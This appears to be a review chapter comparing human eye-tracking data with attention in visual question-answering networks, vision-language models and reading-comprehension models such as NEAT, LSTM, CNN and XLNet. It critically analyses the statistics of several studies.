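Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention in Reasoning*, objected that sharpening a blurred picture may not reflect the attention of someone working out an answer. They tracked the eye movements of 20 people with a headset. Each participant read a question for as long as they liked, viewed the image for three seconds, and then answered. The 1,422 questions concerned small objects in busy scenes, and the objects relevant to a question covered at most 4% of the image. Participants answered 77.6% correctly. Because 934 questions drew both right and wrong answers, the researchers could make separate fixation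 maps for people who answered correctly and people who didn't.

They scored these maps against the objects needed for each step of reasoning. For "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", those objects are the jeans, the girl and the bag. They computed the score, AiR-E, by rescaling each map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averaging the values inside the box around the relevant object. A score of 2 means that attention inside the box averages two standard deviations above the mean of the whole image.

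| Reasoning step | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Network, objects | Network, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading off an attribute, such as colour | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| Finding an object of a given kind | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Comparing objects | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.20 | −0.11 |

People who answered correctly looked more at the relevant objects than people who answered wrongly, in all eight kinds of step that Chen and colleagues distinguished. Both groups made about ten fixations per image and favoured the centre equally, so neither factor explains the difference. However, wrong answers were less common, so the maps for wrong answers generally combine data from fewer people and contain more noise, which could account for part of the gap.

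The two network columns differ in what the attention weights apply to. In the grid version, the network assigns weights to equal-sized cells of the image. In the other, it assigns them only to boxes that a separate program has drawn around objects. This second network can put little weight on empty background, so some of its advantage comes from the boxes rather than from what the attention mechanism learned. The use of a grid may also partly explain the low agreement in the networks of 2016.

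The recordings also showed when the question starts to affect gaze. For 299 images with at least two questions, Chen and colleagues compared the fixation maps for different questions about the same picture. The rank correlation was 0.68 in the first second, 0.54 in the next and 0.44 in the last. People apparently take in the scene first and only then turn to what the question requires, although their gaze may also diverge over time for other reasons. Maps that sum all three seconds mix the two phases, and their correlation across questions was 0.71. A network could therefore match much of human gaze on an image without using the question.

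The networks showed no such progression. Those that computed several attention maps in sequence mostly attended immediately to the objects for the third or fourth step and largely skipped the objects for earlier steps.

Chen and colleagues also changed the attention weights in one network directly. Replacing them with random weights lowered accuracy by 7.39 points, and placing them on the relevant objects raised it by 8.00. Attention therefore affected the answers but did not fully determine them. The network sometimes answered correctly without attending to the relevant objects, for example because one answer was common in the training data. At other times it attended to the right object but failed to recognise it.

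### Gaze on the question itself

Neither dataset recorded how people read the question. Ekta Sood, who led the 2020 comparison on film plots, later recorded this with colleagues in *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel et al., 2021). They used a high-speed eye tracker to record 49 people as they read a question and then viewed the image, with no time limit for either. The dataset has 3,990 question-image pairs, each with recordings from three people. The researchers chose questions that are easy for people but hard for networks.

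The VQA-HAT maps, which were made by sharpening, had a rank correlation of 0.612 with these gaze recordings on the same images, compared with 0.769 between the gaze maps of different participants. Sharpening is thus a usable substitute for gaze, but a network whose attention matched the sharpening maps perfectly would still differ from human gaze.

Sood and colleagues compared gaze with five networks that placed first or second in an annual visual question-answering competition between 2017 and 2020. They trained each network twelve times and kept the nine most accurate runs.

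| Network | Accuracy | Correlation over image | Correlation over question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.24% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, regions | 67.24% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.91% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

The image correlations are about twice those of the 2016 networks, but they again look less impressive beside the central spot, whose correlation with individual participants' gaze averaged 0.473. The networks were scored against maps averaged over three participants. Those maps are less noisy, so the spot would probably have scored higher against them.

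Three of the five networks had slightly negative correlations with human attention over the question text. This may be due as much to how the researchers extracted the weights as to the networks themselves. Pythia and MFB weight the words before combining them with the image. MCAN is a transformer, and Sood and colleagues took its weights from a final step, where a weight no longer corresponds to a single word. Questions are also short, and in a five-word question like "How ripe are the bananas?", swapping two words in the ranking can change the correlation a great deal.

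The main result comes from a regression that Sood and colleagues used to predict whether each network would answer a question correctly. The predictors were the correlation of the network's attention with human gaze over the text, the same correlation over the image, and the interaction of the two. Lower similarity over the text went with a lower chance of a correct answer in all five networks. Similarity over the image was a significant predictor in three, the grid version of MCAN, BAN and Pythia. The evidence for Pythia is weak, because its t-value of 1.83 is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. Similarity over the text predicted accuracy more consistently but not always more strongly, since the largest t-value for either kind of similarity, 8.32, was for the image in the grid version of MCAN.

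Sood and colleagues conclude that more human-like attention to the question would improve the networks. The regression can't show this, because a clearly worded question might both attract similar attention from people and networks and be easier to answer. The comparison between networks also suggests otherwise, since the most accurate network's attention to the question had almost no similarity to that of human readers. The t-values indicate how reliable the association is, but not how many more answers a network would get right.

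### Current models on questions about images

Vision-language models have since replaced networks of this kind. In these models, a transformer processes pieces of the image and the words of the question together, then writes an answer one token at a time. Each answer token has its own set of attention weights, so the result of a comparison with human attention depends even more on how researchers combine those weights into one map.

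In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) applied several methods to the same answers from one such model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, and compared the results with VQA-HAT. The rank correlation with the human maps was 0.015 for raw attention averaged over layers and −0.010 for attention rollout. A method that combines attention with gradients gave −0.153 when applied to all layers and 0.171 when restricted to the last twelve. Shen's own version, which weights deeper layers and more relevant answer tokens more heavily, gave 0.250.

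Raw attention may have performed poorly partly because of an image equivalent of the first-token effect in text models. *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 that receive high weights whatever the text is about, and illustrates this with maps for many different words. Averaging over words and layers preserves these peaks, which are unrelated to the question.

Shen also removed parts of the image and measured how quickly the model lost confidence in its answer. The score is lower when the removed parts matter more. Over the first 30% of the image, it was 0.723 when Shen removed the areas with the highest raw attention, 0.617 when he removed the areas his method ranked highest, and 0.589 when he removed the areas that people had sharpened. The model therefore depended on the regions that people considered necessary. Its raw attention barely correlated with those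 regions, but this is poor evidence that the model used different parts of the picture.

In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) did not use attention weights. They searched for a small part of the image that makes the original answer much less likely when removed and likely again when restored. For LLaVA models, the resulting maps had a rank correlation of about −0.20 with VQA-HAT. Shen argues that the method may explain this, because it favours small, scattered areas, while people sharpen whole objects. Shen used a different model and possibly different questions, so the two results don't settle which account is right. Even Shen's correlation of 0.250 is no higher than what Das and colleagues found in 2016, and well below the correlation for their central spot.

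A model can also answer correctly when its focus differs from people's. When asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed, people concentrated on the player, while Shen's map of the model's focus highlighted the clay surface and the lines, and the model answered correctly. Xing and colleagues examined 100 answers and found some that were wrong even though the focus was sensible, especially on spatial and reasoning questions, and others that were correct even though the focus was implausible. Changing a model's vision component altered its focus significantly, but using a larger language component did not.

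Two projects have used real gaze data. For *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 32 students answering yes/no questions about charts, producing 4,638 gaze maps. They compared these maps with attention in the early layers of four vision-language models and found that the models often attended to irrelevant parts of a chart.

In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) collected 7,109 trials in which people answered questions that involved reading charts, counting, or finding something in a detailed image. The researchers used the points in the image that a model names as it reasons, rather than its attention weights. They turned these points into a probability map and measured how well it predicted human fixations, in bits per fixation. One bit means the map gives a typical fixation twice the probability that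 a uniform map would.

A version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, trained to name points but not on gaze, scored 0.71 bits. Further training, also without gaze data, mainly rewarded correct answers and raised the score to 0.99 bits and accuracy from 64.2% to 68.8%. This brought the model closer to human gaze, but only to about half the human benchmark of 1.97 bits, which used some people's fixations to predict those of others. The scores are relative to a uniform map, so some of the model's score could come from favouring the centre of the image. Sarch and colleagues also note that the measure does not capture internal attention or the order and length of fixations.

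### Looking without a question to answer

Other recent work reports higher agreement, but on different tasks. In *UIGaze* (2026), nine models predicted where people would look on screenshots of user interfaces during timed viewing. After seven seconds of viewing, GPT-5.4 had the highest Pearson correlation at 0.408, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.344, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.144. Because the models were asked to predict human gaze, these scores don't show what a model attends to when it answers a question. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers scene description and a social task. A preference for the centre again predicted gaze well, but the four models trained for that comparison still predicted fixations beyond this preference.

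Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 to name the places they would examine, either to find an object or to remember the scene. When the object was present, Qwen's search points correlated at 0.73 with the fixations of people searching for it and at 0.15 with those of people viewing freely. Much of the 0.73 arises because both the people and the model located the object. In scenes without the object, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19, so the model had also picked out places where people expect such an object to be. Zhang's maps of the models' attention weights matched human gaze less well than the named points did, but they still matched best when the people and the model had the same goal.

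## News articles read with and without the question in mind

Researchers give two groups the same text and show only one group the question beforehand, to separate the question's effect from the effects of word length, rarity and layout.

In the conference presentation *Modeling Task Effects in Human Reading with Neural Attention*, Hahn and Keller (2017) used 20 newspaper texts and 20 readers, ten in each group. Each question was a sentence with a name missing, and readers chose the name from four options after finishing the text. One text was about a hummus recall, and readers had to say in which state a sample from a store had tested positive for Listeria (Michigan, according to the text).

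| | Question after the text | Question before the text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words fixated | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| First fixation (ms) | 221 | 195 |
| First-pass reading time (ms) | 261 | 211 |
| Total fixation duration (ms) | 338 | 263 |
| Correct answers | 70% | 89% |

Readers who knew the question fixated fewer words and spent less time on each. Knowing the question cut reading time roughly in half, from about 169 to 89 milliseconds per word of text (the share of words fixated multiplied by the total fixation duration). These readers still answered more questions correctly, perhaps because the other group had to remember every name in the story in case a question asked for it.

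Readers spent more extra time on words in the correct answer when they knew the question. In a regression that also included surprisal and position in the text, the coefficient for this difference was 70 milliseconds in total fixation duration and highly significant. In first-pass reading time it was only 13 milliseconds and not significant, which suggests that readers mostly went back to the answer after first passing over it. Neither group spent significantly more time on words that also occurred in the question, although ten readers per group are too few to rule out a small effect.

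### A network that skips words

Hahn and Keller explain these results with a trade-off: people try to do well at whatever they are reading for while fixating as few words as possible. They had already built a neural network on this principle, called NEAT, for ordinary reading. Hahn and Keller (2016), in *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention*, describe how it processes a text:

1. A recurrent network keeps a running vector of the text so far and uses it to predict the next word.
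2. A small attention module receives the next word, the running vector and the probability that the prediction gave to this word. From these it computes a probability of fixating the word, and a random draw settles whether the word is fixated or skipped.
3. If the word is fixated, the recurrent network receives it and updates the running vector. If not, it receives a placeholder with no information about the word.
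4. At the end, a second recurrent network tries to reconstruct the whole text from the final vector.

The attention module receives a word before selecting or skipping it. Hahn and Keller justify this with evidence that people pick up information about a word before their eyes reach it. The module's choice is all-or-nothing, so NEAT can skip words as people do, unlike a network with softmax attention.

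Training minimises the errors in prediction and reconstruction plus a penalty, *α*, for every word fixated. Hahn and Keller first trained the two recurrent networks on text with words randomly left out. They then held them fixed and trained the attention module by trial and error, because the yes-or-no choice of whether to fixate a word has no gradient. The module samples a pattern of fixations, and training makes that pattern more likely if the errors and penalty add up to less than expected. They used about 200 million words of text from the *Daily Mail* and no eye-tracking data.

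The test data were recordings of ten people reading articles from *The Independent*. NEAT predicted correctly whether a person would fixate a word 63.7% of the time. Random guessing at the human fixation rate scored 52.6%, and models trained on eye-tracking data scored 69.9%. But people fixated 61.3% of the words, so a rule that predicts a fixation on every word would be right 61.3% of the time. NEAT is only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than that rule, though the rule can't predict any skipping. NEAT also reproduced known patterns, such as more skipping of short words and function words.

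Hahn and Keller also replaced the attention module's selection of words with the words that people had fixated. The recurrent networks then predicted and reconstructed the text less accurately, performing about the same as with a selection based on word frequency. Human readers therefore don't optimise exactly the same objective as NEAT. The module also had the advantage of being trained for these particular networks.

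For question answering, Hahn and Keller replaced the reconstruction step with the Attentive Reader, an earlier relative of the network described in the first section. The cost became

*−log P(correct answer) + α × (share of words fixated)*

Suppose *α* is 1. Fixating 80% of the words and giving the correct answer a probability of 0.9 produces a loss of 0.11 + 0.80 = 0.91. Fixating 40% and giving it a probability of 0.7 produces a loss of 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76, so training favours the lighter reading. If *α* is 0.5, the losses are 0.51 and 0.56, and training favours the more thorough reading. How much NEAT skips thus depends on *α*, which the researchers choose, so the model should be judged mainly on which words it skips.

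The researchers trained two versions of NEAT on 380,298 pairs of CNN articles and questions. In one, the attention module received the question, as readers did when they saw it first. In the other, only the answering part received it. The researchers then took the part of NEAT's attention that the other predictors could not account for and tested whether it improved predictions of human reading. It improved predictions of both whether people fixated a word and first-pass reading time, where its coefficient was 78 milliseconds with a standard deviation of about 5. This supports the trade-off account, but the coefficient doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the question, since attention learned for any reading task might also have helped.

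In a paper also called *Modeling Task Effects in Human Reading with Neural Attention*, Hahn and Keller (2018) present the trade-off as a new explanation for why people can skip so many words without apparent harm to understanding. In *Eye Movements in Information-Seeking Reading*, Shubi and Berzak (2023) point out that NEAT predicts reading times for individual words but not the sequence of fixations, and does not model how reading relates to comprehension.

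### When the answer has to be inferred

A reader looking for a missing name can skim for capital letters. In *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020) tested whether the question also affects reading when the answer does not appear word for word in the text. Their 269 participants answered OneStop questions. "Hunters" saw the question, without the answer options, before each paragraph, and "gatherers" saw it only afterwards. Neither group could return to the paragraph once the answer options appeared.

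Hunters answered 86.9% of the questions correctly and gatherers 81.9%. Malmaud and colleagues divided each reader's total fixation duration on a word by that reader's time on the whole paragraph, and kept only the trials with correct answers. Hunters spent significantly more time per word inside the critical span than outside it, while gatherers spent slightly less, so the length or difficulty of the words in the span doesn't explain the hunters' extra time. Zou and colleagues likewise found in exam passages that a word's relevance to the question predicts reading time only when people know the question.

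Shubi and Berzak analysed the same readers again, included wrong answers, and separated the text before the critical span from the text after it. The table below combines the differences they report in total fixation duration per word, all relative to gatherers reading the text before the span.

| Part of the paragraph | Gathering (ms) | Hunting (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the critical span | 0 | −60 |
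| Inside the critical span | −19 | −25 |
| After the critical span | −33 | −80 |

Inside the critical span, the two groups' reading times differed by only 6 milliseconds, which was not significant. Knowing the question made people read the words outside the span faster, but it did not make them spend longer on the relevant ones.

This affects comparisons with networks because gaze shares must sum to 1, so the critical span's share rises when people read the rest faster, even if they spend no extra time on the span. Suppose that gatherers spend 220 milliseconds per word before the span, and that a 32-word span sits in the middle of a 109-word paragraph. Based on the figures in the table, the span would then get 29% of the looking time in gathering, almost exactly its share of the words, and 35% in hunting. Hunters would still spend about two thirds of their time on other words, so a network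 that put nearly all its attention weight on the evidence for the answer would differ considerably from a person reading with the same question in mind.

### Rereading and wrong answers

On their first pass through the text, hunters read somewhat faster than gatherers in all three parts of the paragraph, including the critical span. They spent more time than gatherers on the span only when later visits were counted, as with the names in Hahn and Keller's texts. Hunters looked back within the span more often than gatherers did, and were more likely to return to it from the text that followed. A comparison that uses only first-pass reading time could therefore miss most of the effect of the question.

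Shubi and Berzak divide hunting into three stages: seek, solve and wrap-up. Readers first skim at a fairly constant speed, then slow down and reread when they find the relevant passage, and then speed up towards the end. Word length, frequency and surprisal affected hunters about as strongly as gatherers inside the critical span, and less strongly outside it. The usual controls for word properties may therefore need different coefficients for different parts of the text, since a long word slows a skimming reader less than a careful one.

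The answers people chose were also related to where they had looked. OneStop's wrong options misinterpret the critical span, rely on a different part of the paragraph, or have no support in the text.

| Answer chosen by hunters | Share of trials | More time per word inside the critical span? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.9% | Yes |
| Misinterprets the critical span | 7.6% | Yes |
| Relies on another part of the text | 4.0% | No significant difference |
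| No support in the text | 1.5% | Barely significant (p = 0.049) |

People who misinterpreted the critical span had thus looked in the right place and still answered wrongly, much as one of the image networks attended to the right object but failed to recognise it. The last two rows cover only 409 of 7,344 trials, but the extra time people spent on the span was significantly shorter there than in the first two rows. Confusing questions might explain part of this difference, since they could both scatter people's gaze and lead them to wrong answers.

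### Searching for candidates and checking them

In *Human Behavior Inspired Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zheng and colleagues (2019) propose a similar two-stage account, based on a laboratory experiment with 32 people and 60 tasks. They suggest that readers first search the text for possible answers, then compare and verify them to reach a final answer. They found that attention is influenced by factors that depend on the question, such as whether a word belongs to the answer and how well it matches the question, and by factors that don't, including the word's position, part of speech and rarity across documents.

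Both accounts begin with a search, but they explain rereading differently. Zheng and colleagues propose that people return to a passage to check a candidate answer against the alternatives. The OneStop recordings fit this explanation, since readers who had the question in advance often went back to the critical span from later text. But these readers hadn't yet seen the answer options and knew that the paragraph was about to disappear, so they may have gone back to memorise the passage. NEAT has no counterpart to this checking, because it processes each word once, in order, and cannot return to a word it has skipped.

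### Recovering the question from eye movements

Berzak and colleagues published the full OneStop collection in December 2025. It contains 152 hours of recordings, with 180 readers in each condition and about 2.6 million words, counting each word once for every person who read it. In each condition, 20 people read each paragraph with a given question, and ten of them read a simplified version. Averages over this many readers are much less noisy than Hahn and Keller's. Participants also read two of their articles a second time with new questions, so researchers can compare how the same person reads the same paragraph for different purposes. However, memory of the first reading also helps with the second.

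If a question shapes people's gaze, it should be possible to infer the question from the gaze. Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, tested this with the half of the collection in which people read with a question in mind. Each paragraph has three questions, two of which share a critical span. Given one person's eye movements on one paragraph, a program had to pick the question that person had seen.

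| Method | All three questions | Different spans | Same span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.0% | 55.3% | 49.9% |
| Text vector weighted by reading times | 33.4% | 55.1% | 50.0% |
| Reading times matched to word–question similarity | 34.2% | 54.8% | 51.1% |
| Recurrent network | 41.8% | 65.6% | 52.1% |
| Transformer (RoBERTEye-Fixations) | 49.3% | 70.9% | 57.3% |

Chance is above 50% in the middle column because two of the three questions belong to one span. A random guess picks the right span with probability 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9, or about 56%. The transformer did much better than that. It also did somewhat better than chance at telling apart two questions about the same span, where the location of the relevant passage doesn't help. It beat the other methods on paragraphs and readers absent from its training data, too.

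The two methods in the second and third rows, which use only the gaze distribution, performed at or very near chance. Hadar and colleagues suggest that one person's reading times on one paragraph are too noisy. The methods are also crude. They use vectors from a standard RoBERTa model without any training on the recordings, so a better method might extract more from the same gaze distribution.

Hadar and colleagues removed parts of the transformer's input and found that it relied mainly on the order in which people fixated the words, which a gaze distribution discards, and much less on features of individual fixations such as their length. The transformer's confidence in the correct question was also higher when people spent longer inside the critical span and lower when they spent longer outside it, in line with Shubi and Berzak's results.

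In a harder version of the task, language models had to write the question themselves. Hadar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini on text descriptions of the eye movements, and gave Gemini 3 Pro ten examples. On new paragraphs, questions generated with the eye movements scored better on most measures than questions generated from the text alone. But the wrong question a person had written about the same critical span was still closer in wording and meaning to the true question than anything the models produced.

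## Film plots and web answers: two studies from 2020 with opposite results

Hahn and Keller designed NEAT to imitate readers, including which words they skip. Most question-answering networks are not designed to do this, and Sood and colleagues tested whether their attention resembles that of readers anyway. They tracked people's gaze as they answered questions about film plots and compared it with the attention weights of three kinds of network. The two older kinds gave more correct answers on texts where their attention was closer to the readers'. XLNet, a transformer and the most accurate of the three, showed no clear relation between accuracy and similarity to readers. Also in 2020, in *Do People and Neural Nets Pay Attention to the Same Words*, Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues tracked the eyes of people judging answers to questions and reported a similarity between their attention and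 that of a transformer.

### Two sets of plots, two groups of readers

The film questions come from MovieQA, which has almost 15,000 questions about the plots of 408 films. Each question has one correct answer and four wrong ones. Sood and colleagues chose 32 texts of about 200 to 250 words, with one question each. The questions included 16 that most of the older networks had answered wrongly and 16 that most had answered correctly. The recordings, from 23 native English speakers, form a dataset called MQA-RC.

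Eighteen of these people read the 16 hard texts under three conditions. In the first, they saw the plot, the question and the five options. In the second, they saw the plot and the question but gave their own answer. In the third, they answered from memory after the plot was removed. Each person read each text in only one condition. The comparison with the networks uses only the first condition, in which about six people read each hard text. Five new participants then read all 16 easy texts, always in the first condition. To even out the amount of data, the researchers used only 15 of the original 18 people, which left about five readers per text in both sets.

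People chose the correct option about 98% of the time on the texts that were hard for the networks and 95% of the time on the easy ones, although Sood and colleagues had expected texts that were easier for networks to be easier for people too. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, but what made the hard texts difficult for the networks caused readers no visible trouble.

The dataset also records which name each pronoun refers to. People looked longer at the names than at the pronouns, which Sood and colleagues take as a sign that readers resolve pronouns easily. But names tend to be longer and rarer than "he" or "she", so people would probably have looked longer at them anyway.

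To get the gaze distribution, the researchers counted how often a reader's gaze fell on each word and divided by the total count for the text. They treat this count as a measure of looking time, which is correct if they counted the eye tracker's samples, taken 600 times a second. If they counted fixations, the count can disagree with looking time. In a published extract from the recordings, one reader fixated on "women" only once and on "growing" twice, but looked at "women" for about twice as long (950 milliseconds, compared with a total of 462).

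### Word weights from the LSTM and CNN

One of the older networks is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information over long stretches of text. The other is a CNN (convolutional neural network), which computes each word's vector from a small window of neighbouring words. Sood and colleagues rebuilt both from a 2018 design by Matthias Blohm and colleagues, in which attention works in two stages. The first stage compares words:

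*G = softmax(XᵀP)* and *H = XG*

*P* contains the vectors of the plot's words, and *X* those of the question or one answer option. *XᵀP* has a score for each pair of plot word and question word. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and *H* gives each plot word a mixture of the question words that fit it best. The network compares this mixture with the plot word. In the second stage, it weights whole sentences in a similar way before scoring the answer options.

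Sood and colleagues used only the word stage because they found that the sentence stage put nearly all its weight on one sentence, which made it unsuitable for comparison with gaze. The word weights were spread much more evenly. Sood and colleagues do not explain how they reduced the many weights per plot word in table *G* to a single number.

Leaving out the sentence stage makes these networks look much more like readers than they might otherwise. Suppose a plot has 11 sentences of 20 words, and that both the readers' gaze and the network's word weights are perfectly even. The KL divergence between them is then zero. If the sentence stage gives 0.99 to one sentence and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other ten, multiplying the two stages leaves 200 of the 220 words with a weight of 0.00005 each, and the divergence rises to 3.9 nats. The network uses both stages to answer, so the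 word weights alone describe only part of its attention and omit the stage that picks out where in the plot the answer is.

### The maximum in XLNet's last layer

XLNet learned language by predicting words in shuffled orders, so that a prediction could use words on both sides of the missing one. Sood and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer version, with 16 attention heads per layer, on MovieQA. Its input was the plot, the question and one answer option.

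The researchers took the weights from the last layer, a table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers for each answer option. They reduced it to one number per token by taking "the maximum value in each token vector", then divided by the sum. The description leaves some doubt about which numbers they compared. A token has a row of weights that it places on other tokens, and a column of weights that other tokens place on it. The two maxima can differ a good deal, as in this invented example:

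| Token placing the weight | on "Anna" | on "left" | on "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| left | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Rome | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Score from the row maximum** | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| **Score from the column maximum** | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

"Rome" receives the most attention, and the column maximum ranks it first. The row maximum ranks "Anna" first because "Anna" concentrates its own weight on a single word. If Sood and colleagues used the rows, which seems the more natural reading, their XLNet scores measure how narrowly each word attends to others, and there is little reason to expect those scores to match looking time.

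Even the column maximum has drawbacks, because it ranks a word with one strong link above a word with moderate links from all the others. The weights in the last layer are also only loosely tied to individual words. Sood and colleagues chose that layer because the LSTM and CNN compute their attention late, after they have processed the words. The weights therefore come from a similar point in each network, but they still don't have the same meaning.

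### Divergence and correct answers

For each kind of network, Sood and colleagues kept the nine best trained versions and averaged their attention weights. For each text, they calculated the KL divergence between these averages and the readers' average gaze distribution. They also counted how many of the nine versions answered the question correctly, and computed the Spearman correlation between this count and the divergence over the 32 texts. A negative correlation means that more versions tended to be right on texts where the network's attention was closer to human gaze.

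| Network | Spearman correlation | p-value | Accuracy of the nine versions voting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.73 | below 0.001 | 84.4% |
| CNN | −0.72 | below 0.001 | 82.6% |
| XLNet | −0.16 | 0.381 | 91.0% |

The accuracies were measured on MovieQA's validation questions, and the correlations on the 32 texts only. Sood and colleagues conclude that similarity to human attention is associated with better performance in the LSTM and CNN but not in XLNet.

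The first two correlations are very strong for data of this kind, perhaps because of how the texts were selected. An LSTM vote that is right 84% of the time would fail on about five of 32 randomly chosen questions, but here the networks mostly failed on 16. The sample consists of two groups from opposite ends of the accuracy scale, so any difference in divergence between them will appear as a correlation with accuracy.

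The grouping could produce a strong correlation by itself. Suppose the divergence is lower on every easy text than on every hard one, but within each set is unrelated to the number of correct versions. Ranked from 1 to 32, the two sets have average ranks of 8.5 and 24.5, each 8 away from the overall average of 16.5. The covariance of the two rankings is then −8 × 8 = −64. The variance of the ranks is (32² − 1)/12 = 85.25, so the expected correlation is −64/85.25, or −0.75. Ties in the number of correct versions would strengthen it, up to −0.87 if all nine versions failed on every hard text and succeeded on every easy one.

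Two well-separated groups would thus give values of about −0.73 and −0.72, as observed, even if divergence and performance were unrelated across the texts within each group. Sood and colleagues also remark that the networks' performance seems to drop at a specific level of divergence. Either two separate clusters or a real threshold would look like that on a plot.

Divergence might differ between the sets for several reasons, only some of which concern the networks. Nobody read both sets, and the same five people produced the gaze data for all 16 easy texts, so any peculiarity in how they read affects half the sample. The readers of the hard texts had also been switching between three tasks, and someone who has just had to answer from memory may read the next plot more thoroughly, even with the text still available. The plots themselves may also differ in ways that affect gaze, such as the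 number of names.

Two calculations on the existing data would help. The first is the correlation within the 16 hard texts and within the 16 easy texts, since the readers and tasks stay the same in each group. The second is the correlation between XLNet's divergence and the number of *LSTM* versions that answered correctly. Sood and colleagues plot these two quantities together but do not report their correlation. If it were also strongly negative, the cause would have to be something in the texts or the readers that affects every network's divergence, rather than a failure of the LSTM's attention.

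### A network that was almost always right

The missing correlation for XLNet has a simpler explanation. All or almost all of its nine versions must have answered correctly on nearly every text, so the number of correct versions barely varied. Sood and colleagues write at one point that most versions answered the questions correctly, and at another that all nine always did. The second statement can't be literally true, because the correlation would be undefined if the number never varied.

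With so little variation, a strong correlation is impossible. If XLNet made only one mistake, and made it on the text with the highest divergence of all 32, the Spearman correlation would still be only −0.30, which is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09). The reported −0.16 is therefore compatible with resemblance and accuracy in XLNet being unrelated or quite strongly related.

Sood and colleagues mention the likely cause, which is that they chose the texts based on the other two networks' successes and failures. A fair test would choose them based on XLNet's successes and failures. The nine versions voting together got about 176 of the 1,958 validation questions wrong (9%), which is more than enough for a hard set of 16.

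### Was XLNet less like the readers?

The correlation of −0.73 doesn't show that the LSTM attends like a person, because it measures whether resemblance to human gaze tracks accuracy, not how close the resemblance is. A network's attention could differ greatly from human gaze on every text, and the network could still do better on texts where the difference is slightly smaller. A network whose attention is close to human gaze on every text could also make its few errors at random.

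For the resemblance itself, Sood and colleagues compared the average divergence of the three networks.

| Comparison | Difference in average KL divergence | t-value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM minus XLNet | −0.003 | −2.835 | < 0.01 |
| LSTM minus CNN | −0.001 | −1.098 | 0.27 |
| CNN minus XLNet | −0.001 | −1.736 | 0.17 |

The LSTM's attention was closer to the readers' than XLNet's was, and the difference is statistically significant. The average divergences are all around 0.02, so the difference is roughly 15%. It is hard to say whether 15% matters, because Sood and colleagues give no divergence for a network that weights every word equally, for a prediction from word length, or for one group of readers compared with another. If equal weights also scored about 0.02, none of the three networks would have captured anything specific about where people look.

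Equal weights are a strong baseline here because readers look at much of a short text, and KL divergence, as in the museum example, gives better scores to even weights than to narrowly concentrated ones. The LSTM's evenly spread word weights benefit from this whether or not they pick out the right words. That benefit could easily explain a difference of 0.003, as could taking weights from the word stage of one network and a maximum over the last layer of the other. Sood and colleagues do not report how the ranking changes with a different layer or a mean instead of a maximum.

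Sood and colleagues infer that "we should not force all model types to emulate human visual attention". The accuracy figures give this some support. XLNet beat the LSTM by 6.6 percentage points, although the two models differed only slightly in their divergence from human gaze, and the direction of that difference is uncertain. A model therefore doesn't need to resemble human attention more closely to be more accurate. But XLNet had also been pretrained on far more text, which probably accounts for much of its lead, and the comparison can't show whether it would have done better or worse with more human-like attention. Sood and colleagues leave open whether the lack of similarity comes from the pretraining or the architecture, and propose comparing XLNet with other pretrained models such as BERT.

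### Judging answers to open questions

Bolotova and colleagues studied non-factoid questions, such as "Why do flywheels break?", which call for an explanation or a description instead of a name or a date. Participants judged answers to such questions while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Co-author Yukun Zheng had led the 2019 experiment on how readers search for candidate answers and verify them.

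Bolotova and colleagues report that the attention of a fine-tuned BERT was similar to the attention people paid to words when judging the answers. This looks like the opposite of the film-plot result, where the fine-tuned transformer was the network whose attention differed most from the readers'.

The difference in task may matter. Someone choosing among five statements about a plot can stop once one fits, but judging whether an explanation is good requires considering most of it, including parts that are irrelevant or wrong, so the words that matter for the judgement cover more of the text.

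The two results are also less contradictory than they look. Sood and colleagues found that a transformer's last layer was only slightly less similar to human gaze than an LSTM's word weights, and they found no correlation between XLNet's similarity to human gaze and its accuracy. A transformer's attention can be similar to people's even if an LSTM's is slightly more similar, or if the similarity is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

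## Exam passages: reading time predicted from transformer attention

Both comparisons from 2020 took a transformer's attention weights from its last layer. Zou and colleagues used the weights from all layers and heads together to predict how long people spend on each word of an exam passage. Their project, with 800 passages and 162 participants, is also much larger than the one on film plots. Predicted and actual reading times had a correlation of about 0.5. The researchers take this as support for the task-optimisation hypothesis, which holds that people distribute their attention over a text in the way that best serves their task. However, the networks reached most of this correlation before they had learned to answer any questions.

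### Local and global questions

The passages come from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese schools. Each is 117 to 456 words long and has one question. Of the 800 questions, 520 are local, meaning that the answer depends on a detail such as a cause, a fact or an inference from a fact (for example, "In Scotland, you will probably see ___"). The other 280 are global and concern the whole passage's theme, purpose or best title. The longest string of words that a question shares with its passage averages only 1.8 words.

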